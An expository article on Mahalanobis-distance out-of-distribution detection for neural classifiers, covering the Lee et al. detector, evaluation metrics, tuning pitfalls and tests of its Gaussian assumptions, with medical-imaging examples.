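# Mahalanobis-distance out-of-distribution detection, with class labels and with clusters

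## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a model's features

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives an input that does not resemble its training data. Mahalanobis-distance detection is a family of methods that do this using a neural network's features, the numbers it computes internally for each input. These methods model the features of the training data as one or more clusters and flag a new input whose features lie far from every cluster. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cluster relative to how widely the cluster spreads in that direction.

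An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Machine-learning models commonly make no provision for OOD inputs, because they are built on the assumption that every input in use will be ID. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

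A model that estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from a hand X-ray shows what happens when the assumption fails. The company 16Bit trained the model on 12,612 hand X-rays, and it won a 2017 contest of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). In 2021, Yi, Arun and colleagues gave it 50 hand X-rays and seven kinds of unsuitable picture, including chest X-rays and photographs of street numbers. It did not distinguish the hands from the other pictures. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, report that many subtler, clinically plausible changes, such as rotating an image or adjusting its brightness and contrast, also significantly raised the model's errors. They advise hospitals to consider OOD detection before using such a model.

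An image of a street number is far OOD for a bone-age model because it clearly does not resemble the training data. A hand X-ray from a machine with a slightly brighter setting is near OOD because it closely resembles that data. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, distinguish semantic shift, where new categories appear, from covariate shift, where the categories stay the same and only the look of the inputs changes. They note that most work on OOD detection concerns semantic shift. Unlike the street number, the brighter X-ray is a covariate shift, because it still shows a hand whose bone age can be estimated.

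### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input

Suppose a bone-age model sorts hands into two classes, under ten years and ten or over, and receives an X-ray from a machine set much brighter than any behind its training images. For each class k the network computes a number f_k, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

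where the sum runs over all classes. These probabilities always add up to 1, and they cover only the classes in the training labels. "Not a usable X-ray" is not among them, so the whole of the probability has to go to the two age groups. The larger of the two probabilities is the model's confidence, and it depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. If the extra brightness happens to stretch the gap, confidence goes up, although nothing in the training data says how such an image should come out.

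For a large class of networks this stretching is a theorem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied ReLU networks, whose layers replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its logits are plain weighted sums of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Beyond some value of α the point αx never leaves its region again, and from there on the logits are

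$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

with a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. The gap between the largest logit and any other then grows in proportion to α, and the confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two rows of V are identical, a condition that the paper describes as very weak. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to tone down confidence, only delays the effect.

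Raising the brightness of an image multiplies its pixels by a factor, which is roughly what the theorem describes, except that pixels have a maximum value. Hein and colleagues say that their result does not apply directly to images because of this limit. Real images also do not always behave as the result would suggest. In *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021), Park, Hong and colleagues trained a network to tell boys' hands from girls' on X-rays from the RSNA bone-age collection. When they brightened the test images step by step, the network's confidence fell somewhat. In the same paper, a network trained on book reviews from 2005 to judge whether they were positive or negative grew more confident as the test reviews got more recent. A network's high confidence on an input therefore does not rule out that the input is OOD.

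Changes to training can help. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on these images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives the network an extra class and proves that this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data. But a hospital that has bought a bone-age model cannot retrain it, so it needs a post-hoc detector, which works on an already trained model.

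### What a post-hoc detector does

The features of an input are the vector of m numbers that one layer of the network produces for it. Unless a paper names another layer, this is the penultimate layer, just before the output. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's features. For ResNet18, the small image network that Park and colleagues used on the X-rays, m is 512.

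A score computed from the whole feature vector can detect an X-ray whose features are far from the training data in a direction to which the final layer gives no weight. A score computed from the output probabilities misses this shift because those probabilities depend only on the final layer's logits, and with two classes, only on a single number, the difference between them.

A detector of this kind works in three steps:

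1. Fit. Run the training data through the network, collect the features, and summarise where they lie. This happens once.
2. Score. Run a new input through the network and compute from its features one number that says how badly it fits the summary. A large number suggests OOD.
3. Compare. If the number exceeds a threshold, flag the input, which in the hospital would mean handing the X-ray to a radiologist.

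The usual way to set the threshold is to score ID inputs that weren't used in the fitting and pick a value that most of them, often 95%, stay under. At 95%, about one ordinary X-ray in twenty will raise a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms that waste the radiologist's time but lets more unfamiliar images through, so a person has to choose the balance.

### Describing a cloud of features

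The methods that follow use a Gaussian as the summary in step 1. If a network has only two features, we can plot each training image as a dot on a plane, and the mean is the centre of the cloud of dots. The variance of a feature is the average squared distance of the dots from the mean along that feature's axis. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical spread in the feature's own units. To distinguish a round cloud from a slanting one, we also need the covariance of the two features, which is the average product of their deviations from the mean. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

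The covariance matrix Σ holds all of this at once, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. For N training inputs with features z_i and mean μ,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^T$$

A multivariate Gaussian is the bell curve in several dimensions, and its mean and covariance matrix determine it. On the sheet of paper, the dots are densest at the mean and thin out in ellipses around it. The ellipses are long in the directions where the dots spread widely and short where they are close together.

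Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.8, so that the training data form a narrow ellipse along the rising diagonal. The variance is 1.8 along that diagonal and only 0.2 across it. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.83 units from the centre. But (2, 2) lies along the ellipse, 2.1 standard deviations out, and roughly one training example in nine lies further out than that. The point (2, −2) lies across the ellipse, 6.3 standard deviations out, and a Gaussian would put only about two examples in a billion further out. Neither point has an unusual value on either feature alone, but the combination of values in (2, −2) is very rare. The Mahalanobis distance measures distance from the centre in these standard deviations, so it is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 6.3 for (2, −2).

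The method works the same way with 512 features, but the covariance matrix then has 131,328 distinct entries, all of which have to be estimated from the training data.

### Measuring how well a detector works

Most papers use two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input as more likely to be OOD than a randomly chosen ID input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", because ID inputs are the positives in this convention. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, reports as its main result a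 fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

An invented test has twenty ID inputs and five OOD inputs. Eighteen of the ID inputs have the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 18, and two outliers score 40 and 41. The OOD inputs score 20, 25, 30, 35 and 50.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one OOD input and one ID input, in which the OOD input scores higher. There are 100 pairs here. The four OOD inputs between 20 and 35 each score higher than eighteen ID inputs, and the one at 50 scores higher than all twenty. That gives 4 × 18 + 20 = 92 pairs, so AUROC is 92%. For FPR95, the threshold has to accept nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, which puts it at 40. Four of the five OOD inputs score below 40 and are also accepted, so FPR95 is 80%.

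The same detector therefore looks very good by AUROC and nearly useless by FPR95. AUROC averages over all pairs, and the two odd ID inputs spoil only a few of them. FPR95 depends on the highest ID scores, which here belong to those two inputs. If the ID input at 40 had scored 19 instead, AUROC would have risen only slightly, to 96%, while FPR95 would have dropped from 80% to zero. In the extreme case, where slightly more than 5% of ID inputs score above every OOD input and the rest score below every OOD input, AUROC is still almost 95% and FPR95 is 100%. FPR95 is the more practical number because someone running a detector has to pick one threshold, but in a small test a handful of images can change it greatly.

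Real detectors can also have similar AUROCs but very different FPR95s. In *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier of everyday photographs on close-up pictures of textures. The baseline from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which treats low confidence as the sign of an OOD input, had an AUROC of 74.5% and an FPR95 of 82.7%. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class had an AUROC of 75.0% and an FPR95 of 51.5%.

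Park and colleagues also used AUROC to compare the same two scores on three kinds of gradual change. Their face network learned to predict gender from pictures of 26-year-olds.

| Test inputs | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays at 0.8 times normal brightness | 50.2% | 53.3% |
| Hand X-rays at twice normal brightness | 62.5% | 85.8% |
| Book reviews from 2014 (training data from 2005) | 38.9% | 76.8% |
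| Faces of one-year-olds (training data aged 26) | 80.7% | 51.2% |

On slightly darkened X-rays, which are near OOD, both scores are close to chance. On X-rays at double brightness, the distance does much better than confidence. Confidence scores 38.9% on book reviews, which is worse than chance, because the network was more confident about the new reviews than about the old ones. On faces, confidence does better than the distance. The features of small children moved into the space between the male and female clusters, where confidence drops, but they still overlapped the training features, so the distance did little to tell them apart. Using features therefore doesn't guarantee a better detector, because the result depends on where the features of the unfamiliar inputs fall.

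That dependence is also why nobody should tune a detector on the OOD data used to test it. Most detectors have settings, such as which layer to read, and it is possible to try several and keep whichever best separates the test set. A detector tuned on over-bright X-rays may end up measuring little more than brightness, so that it gets a high AUROC on bright images but misses a chest X-ray of normal brightness. In a hospital, the next unfamiliar input is by definition one that nobody collected beforehand. Early results need to be read with this in mind. Park and colleagues point out that ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector both assumed that OOD examples were available for tuning, and they ran versions that do not need them. Hein and colleagues likewise did not choose separate settings for each test set or train on any of the test sets.

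## The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector, which works on any trained softmax classifier. The detector fits a Gaussian to the features of each labelled class and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Lee et al. also added two refinements that greatly improved their reported results, but most later users have dropped them.

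### Fitting and scoring

The training set has N inputs in C classes. Input i has feature vector z_i and label y_i, and N_c inputs have label c.

1. Average the features of each class to get its mean:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

2. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix from all these differences:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^T$$

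3. Invert Σ and store the result with the class means.
4. For a new input with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean:

$$d_c = (z-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

5. Keep the smallest of these distances as the score:

$$D = \min_c d_c$$

6. Flag the input if D exceeds a threshold τ.

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front of D and call the result a confidence score. Many later papers keep that sign, so in those papers a high score means the input looks in-distribution.

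The covariance matrix in step 2 is the average of the individual classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class size. All classes therefore get ellipses of the same shape and orientation, and only the centres differ. This is a strong assumption, but pooling allows one matrix to be estimated from all the training images. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, 500 for each of its 100 classes. With 512 features, a matrix estimated from 500 images has no inverse, so step 3 would fail if each class had its own matrix. Even a pooled matrix can be hard to invert accurately. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which applies the detector to recordings of brain activity, adds 0.00001 to each diagonal entry before inverting.

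### Distance in units of spread

The formula for d_c is easier to read after a change of axes. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular principal directions, along which the features vary without any correlation between them. In the slanting ellipse of the previous section, these were the rising diagonal and the line across it. Write u_i for the i-th principal direction, λ_i for the variance along it, and y_i for how far the input lies from the class mean in that direction. The squared distance is then a plain sum, as Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write it:

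$$d_c = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad y_i = u_i^T(z-\mu_c)$$

Dividing y_i by the standard deviation √λ_i expresses it in standard deviations, and the squares of these values add up to d_c. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore the Euclidean distance after dividing the coordinate along each principal direction by its standard deviation. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are 2.1 and 6.3 standard deviations from the centre of the slanting ellipse, so their squared distances are 4.4 and 40.

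For an example with two classes, suppose that a bone-age model has only two features. The mean is (0, 0) for children under ten and (10, 0) for older ones, and the shared covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The principal directions are the two axes, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first and 1 along the second. Two new X-rays have features (4, 0) and (0, 3).

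| Features | d to younger class | d to older class | Score D | Euclidean distance to nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16/4 = 4 | 36/4 = 9 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | 9/1 = 9 | 100/4 + 9/1 = 34 | 9 | 3 |

The X-ray at (0, 3) is closer to a class mean than the other X-ray by Euclidean distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is larger. This is because three units along the second feature is three standard deviations, while four units along the first is two.

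### How large a score is suspicious

If the features of a class really do follow the fitted Gaussian, the threshold can come from theory. For an input of that class, each y_i/√λ_i is then an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The distance to the input's own class mean is a sum of m such draws squared, and sums of this kind follow the chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. In two dimensions, the share of inputs beyond a distance t has a simple formula:

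$$P(d_c > t) = e^{-t/2}$$

Setting this share to 5% gives t = 5.99. With that threshold, the detector accepts the X-ray at (4, 0), since 13.5% of the younger class lies further out. It flags the one at (0, 3), because only 1.1% does. A point halfway between the two means, at (5, 0), scores 6.25 for both classes, so the detector flags it too, but only just. (The false-alarm rate over all ID inputs comes out slightly below 5%, because the score uses the nearest class, and this is sometimes nearer than the right one.)

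These numbers are very different in a real network with 512-dimensional features. The square of a draw from a standard normal distribution has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum of 512 independent squared draws has a mean of 512, a variance of 1,024 and a standard deviation of 32. A typical ID input therefore scores about 512, give or take 32, and the 95% threshold is about 566. Almost all ID inputs lie in a shell about 22.6 standard deviations (the square root of 512) from their class mean. Hardly any lie near the mean, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume in 512 dimensions.

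This affects which inputs the detector flags. Suppose an OOD input is typical in every direction but one, so the other 511 directions contribute about 511 to its score. To cross the threshold, it has to deviate by more than seven standard deviations in the remaining direction, compared with a little over two if there were only two dimensions. But the sum is very sensitive to small changes that affect every direction. If the variance of some OOD inputs is 20% larger in each principal direction, which would be hard to see in any one of them, their average score is 614 and the detector flags most of them.

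Over the training data, the squared distance to the right class mean averages exactly m, whatever the distribution of the features, because Σ is computed from the same data. An average near 512 is therefore no evidence that the features are Gaussian. Only the narrow spread of 32 depends on that assumption. In practice, people therefore set the threshold using held-out ID inputs instead of a chi-square table, as *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes. This keeps the false-alarm rate near 5% even if the Gaussian is a poor fit, although a poor fit may still let more OOD inputs through.

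### The argument for Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues' theoretical reason for trying Gaussians comes from linear discriminant analysis, a classification method, and rests on three premises.

1. Within each class c, the features follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c.
2. All the Gaussians have the same covariance matrix Σ.
3. A fixed share β_c of all inputs belongs to class c.

Bayes' rule then says that the probability of class c, given the features z, is proportional to β_c times the density of that class at z. With a shared covariance, this density is the same constant for every class times exp(−d_c/2). Multiplying out the exponent gives

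$$-\tfrac{1}{2}d_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}z^T\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^T\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term on the right does not involve c. It multiplies the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule by the same factor and cancels. What remains is a softmax over the logits

$$f_c = w_c^Tz + b_c, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c$$

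Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what the final layer of a neural classifier computes. This result requires all classes to share one covariance matrix. If each class had its own matrix, the quadratic terms would differ between classes and the logits would not be linear.

In the bone-age example, with equally common classes, the older class's logit minus the younger's is 2.5 times the first feature, minus 12.5, and doesn't depend on the second feature. The softmax therefore assigns the younger class a probability of 92.4% at (4, 0) and 99.9996% at (0, 3), so confidence and distance rank the two X-rays in opposite orders. At (0, 300) the confidence is still 99.9996%, while D is 90,000. Confidence and distance disagree because confidence omits the term that cancelled in Bayes' rule. That term doesn't help to choose between the classes, but it is needed to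 tell whether an input belongs to any of them.

So Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier with linear logits. A post-hoc detector needs the converse, because it starts from a trained softmax classifier and has to assume something about the features. The converse does not hold. Writing p(z) for the density of the features over all inputs and p(z | c) for their density within class c, Bayes' rule also says

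$$p(z \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid z)\,p(z)}{P(c)}$$

A softmax classifier gives only P(c | z), the probability of each class given the features, and does not constrain p(z), the distribution of the features. Any p(z) can be combined with the same softmax to give consistent class distributions p(z | c), and most of these are not Gaussian.

If the second feature in the bone-age example is instead either +1 or −1, with equal probability and regardless of age, its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 1. With the first feature unchanged, the class means, the covariance matrix and the ideal softmax classifier stay the same. But the features now lie on two lines, and the detector gives the best possible score, 0, to an input at (0, 0), where no training input can be.

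Lee and colleagues did not claim to have proved the converse. They wrote that the features of a trained classifier "might" follow class-conditional Gaussians, and they offered three observations from a 34-layer ResNet in support:

- Assigning each test image to the class with the smallest d_c classified about as accurately as the network's own softmax, on CIFAR-10 (a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100), on CIFAR-100 and on the street-number collection SVHN. This was unexpected, since classifiers that model each class as a Gaussian from scratch usually do much worse than a softmax.
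- A t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that neighbours stay together, showed the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as separate clumps.
- With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and TinyImageNet, a collection of 200 kinds of object, as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance separated the two better than either the Euclidean distance or softmax confidence.

The classification result, which Salehi and colleagues take as support for the Gaussian assumption, is rather weak evidence for it. Classification accuracy depends on which mean is nearest, and in the example with the two lines, the nearest mean predicts the class as well as before. A t-SNE plot does not preserve the shapes of clusters, so it can show that the classes are separate but not that they are Gaussian. The comparison of distances is better evidence, but it supports the usefulness of the score rather than the Gaussian assumption.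 Later studies, including Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025), checked the assumption directly and found that it fails badly for some networks.

### Perturbing the input and combining layers

The first refinement changes the input slightly before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class ĉ, computes how the distance to that class responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance:

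$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\, d_{\hat{c}}(x)\right)$$

It then scores x̂ in place of x. The step makes every input look more in-distribution, so it helps only if it does this more for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. ODIN has a similar step that raises softmax confidence, and its designers had observed that the increase tended to be larger for ID images, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The step also takes time. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) count three passes through the network per input, compared with one for a plain score.

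The other refinement uses several layers of the network. An early layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels, and averaging over the grid reduces each channel to one number. The detector fits class means and a shared covariance to these numbers just as it does for the penultimate layer, so that every layer ℓ yields its own score D_ℓ. The final score is a weighted sum:

$$D_{\text{all}} = \sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell D_\ell$$

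Lee and colleagues reasoned that early layers retain more detail about the particular input than the last layers, which mostly keep what distinguishes the classes. On a DenseNet, another image network, early layers often separated ID from OOD images better than the final features did. They chose the weights α_ℓ by training a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell ID from OOD images by their layer scores. Layers that don't help should get a weight near zero. When the detector uses both refinements, it computes a separate perturbation for each layer.

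One of their experiments shows the effect of each part on detecting street numbers from SVHN with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Detector (2018) | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, plain | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| with perturbed input | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| with combined layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

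The plain distance performs better than confidence but much worse than ODIN. Adding either refinement makes it better than ODIN. With both, the detector outperformed ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, ID collection and OOD collection in the study. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, FPR95 fell from 54.4% with ODIN to 9.1% with this detector.

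Lee and colleagues also used the score to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the score detected one of the hardest attacks to detect with an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier detector. Because the method needs only a mean for each class and a shared covariance, they could also add new classes to a trained classifier by computing their means and updating the covariance.

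### Tuning with OOD samples

Much of this success depended on tuning with OOD data. Lee and colleagues set the layer weights and the size of the perturbation using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images for each pair of collections. A detector tested on street numbers had therefore already trained on street numbers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, list the study among those that tuned on test samples. Lee and colleagues report that the tuning images were separate from the test images, but the OOD images in both sets came from the same collection, which is still enough to inflate the results.

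To avoid tuning on OOD images, Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector on adversarial examples. They made these from the ID images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They reported that performance held up and that the detector still beat ODIN, even when ODIN was tuned on real OOD images, but their results varied. With street numbers as the OOD data, FPR95 rose only from 9.2% to 10.4% for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, but from 8.1% to 58.1% for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The detector tuned on adversarial examples had a higher FPR95 than ODIN tuned on OOD images in three of the 18 combinations, all with street numbers as the OOD data.

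Kamoi and Kobayashi measured how well tuning on one OOD dataset works for another. The table gives the AUROC of Lee and colleagues' full detector on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD images used for tuning | Tested on SVHN | Tested on TinyImageNet | Tested on LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.4% | 58.4% | 43.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| LSUN | 92.5% | 98.0% | 98.2% |

After tuning on street numbers, the detector does worse than chance on photographs of scenes. Tuning on TinyImageNet or LSUN does much less harm, and either can replace the other with almost no loss. That might be because Lee and colleagues made both sets by shrinking larger photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, in which case the detector may be responding partly to traces of the shrinking. Other networks were less fragile. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning on street numbers lowered the AUROC on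 LSUN only from 99.3% to 98.4%. But nobody can tell which of these cases applies without samples of the OOD inputs that will turn up later.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, used no OOD data to set up the detector. They gave all layers equal weight and chose the size of the perturbation from ID images alone. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 for street numbers was 9.4%, nearly the same as the 9.2% that Lee and colleagues had reported with tuning. On one trained on CIFAR-100, it was 56.7%, compared with 17.5% with tuning. Hsu and colleagues also trained a network on larger, more varied photographs from 173 categories and tested whether detectors could pick out photographs from 172 other categories. On these near OOD inputs, the untuned Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.6%, close to chance, against 75.1% for softmax confidence. On random noise, which is far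 OOD, it reached 99.9%.

### The form in use today

Some papers avoided the problem by dropping the layer weights. Roady and colleagues used only the final features so that OOD data would not bias the detector, and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) did the same because, it argued, nobody can choose the weights properly when the OOD data are unseen. According to Müller and Hein, researchers have since generally moved to using only the penultimate layer. The usual detector in 2025 and 2026 therefore has neither refinement, and it has no settings to tune on OOD data. Kim and Yoon start from this form and change it to improve detection, as do Müller and Hein.

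Recent papers still use versions with several layers. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) includes one in its comparisons and learns the layer weights from FGSM examples, as Lee and colleagues had suggested. *TrustMix* (2026) takes a plain average over the blocks of a network, but it fits a single Gaussian to each block and uses no classes. It reports that in deeper networks, intermediate features gave a better OOD signal than the last layer alone.

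The case for early layers is strongest where an image's appearance matters more than its category. On one benchmark in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical imaging, using several layers instead of only the penultimate one raised the average AUROC for near OOD images from 63.2% to 91.8% and lowered FPR95 from 83.9% to 25.4%. However, on two of the seven near OOD collections, the multi-layer detector still accepted more than 80% of the OOD images. It also separated covariate-shifted ID images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 99.2%. This sensitivity helps a hospital that wants a warning whenever its scanner changes, but it causes many false alarms if the model still works well on images from the new scanner.

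## When features do not fit the Gaussian model

The Mahalanobis detector works well on some networks and badly on others, and you cannot tell which from a network's accuracy. Müller and Hein compare two networks from 2022 that classify photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of the test images correctly, and ViT-B16-augreg, a vision transformer, classifies 84.5% correctly. For OOD data they used NINCO, a set of photographs cleaned to remove any that show an ImageNet class. The plain Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 58.2% on SwinV2-B and 31.3% on ViT-B16-augreg, so the detector misses almost twice as many OOD images on the more accurate network.

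They hypothesized that the features of SwinV2-B do not meet the detector's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance matrix. They tested each assumption on several networks.

### Are the classes Gaussian?

One test uses the length of the feature vectors, which is the square root of the sum of their squared entries. In many dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian nearly all have about the same length. If the Gaussian has variance λ_i along its i-th principal direction and its mean has coordinate μ_i there, the squared length has the mean and variance

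$$E\|z\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\lambda_i+\mu_i^2), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\|z\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i)$$

Chebyshev's inequality then limits how often the squared length can stray from its mean by ε or more:

$$P\left(\left|\,\|z\|^2-E\|z\|^2\right|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\|z\|^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If every λ_i and every μ_i is 1, the squared length of a feature vector has a mean of 2,048 and a variance of 6,144, so a typical vector has a length of about 45, give or take 0.9. A vector twice as long would have a squared length of 8,192, which is 6,144 above the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one vector in 6,144 can be that far from the mean, and for a Gaussian the true share is much smaller.

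Müller and Hein drew artificial feature vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their lengths with those of the real training features. Within each class, the real lengths varied widely and included far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, while the artificial lengths hardly varied. The ViT's feature lengths roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions.

The other test was a quantile plot. For each training image, they subtracted the class mean from the features, took the value along one direction and divided it by the standard deviation. They then sorted these values and plotted them against the values expected from a standard Gaussian, where 97.5% lie below 1.96 and 99.9% lie below 3.09. Gaussian data give a straight diagonal line. If 99.9% of the real values lay below 5 rather than 3.09, the line would bend away from the diagonal at its end.

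The lines for SwinV2-B and for DeiT3-B16, another transformer from 2022, bent strongly in all three directions that Müller and Hein plotted. The ViT's lines were close to straight. A multivariate Gaussian is a bell curve in every direction, so one clear failure is enough to reject the model, even though they plotted only three of 1,024 directions. However, the plots pool the images of all classes. If every class were Gaussian but some were wide and others narrow, the pooled values would also have heavy tails, so the bent lines show that at least one of the assumptions fails, but not which. The lengths within single classes are more direct evidence against Gaussian classes.

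### Do the classes have equal covariances?

To test the second assumption, Müller and Hein compared the variance of each class with the shared variance, direction by direction. They took the relative difference, squared it, and averaged over all directions and classes. For a class with covariance matrix Σ_c, the average over directions has a closed form:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2)+\mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{m(m+2)}, \qquad A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

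Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is zero if every class has the shared covariance. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B16 and 0.05 for the ViT. The square roots of these values mean that the variance of a class typically differs from the shared value by about 51% in SwinV2-B and 22% in the ViT.

A deviation of this size can make the detector miss OOD inputs, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a network has 512 features, and half of its classes have a variance of 0.5 in every direction while the other half have 1.5. The shared variance is 1, and the deviation score is 0.25, almost the same as for SwinV2-B. If all classes had a variance of 1, the 95% threshold would be about 566. But images from the narrow classes score about 256 and images from the wide ones about 768, so the threshold has to rise to about 829. OOD inputs scattered around a narrow class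 with a variance of 1.2, more than twice the class's own, score about 614. The detector therefore accepts them, though it would have flagged them at a threshold of 566.

In this example, all the false alarms come from the wide classes. SwinV2-B shows a milder form of the same imbalance. When the threshold accepts 95% of ID test images, the rejected 5% come from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. A covariance matrix that fit every class would spread the false alarms more evenly.

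Giving each class its own covariance could improve the fit, but it requires many images per class. Müller and Hein note that Gaussian mixture models, which allow separate covariances, have not so far worked as post-hoc detectors for ImageNet.

### Why short feature vectors look familiar

When Müller and Hein plotted the Mahalanobis distance on SwinV2-B against feature length, the two rose together. Images with long feature vectors got large distances and images with short ones got small distances, whether they were ID or OOD. This explains how a blank image can pass as familiar:

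1. A black or one-colour image has little variation for the network to respond to. Its activations are often small, so its feature vector is short and lies near the origin, the point where all features are zero.
2. Average feature length differs greatly between classes. The classes with short features have means fairly close to the origin.
3. The shared covariance matrix also averages in the classes whose features spread widely, so it overstates the spread of the compact ones.
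4. The distance from the blank image to the nearest class mean is therefore small when the detector divides it by this spread. An ordinary photograph scores about m, and the blank image can easily score less than that.

The formula for the distance shows the effect of length on its own. Multiplying a feature vector z by a factor α gives

$$d_c(\alpha z)=\alpha^2 z^T\Sigma^{-1}z-2\alpha z^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\mu_c^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

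For large α the first term dominates, so a long enough vector is far from every class. At α = 0 only the last term remains, which is the squared distance from the origin to the class mean. If this distance is below the threshold for even one class, the detector accepts every vector close enough to the origin, whatever its direction.

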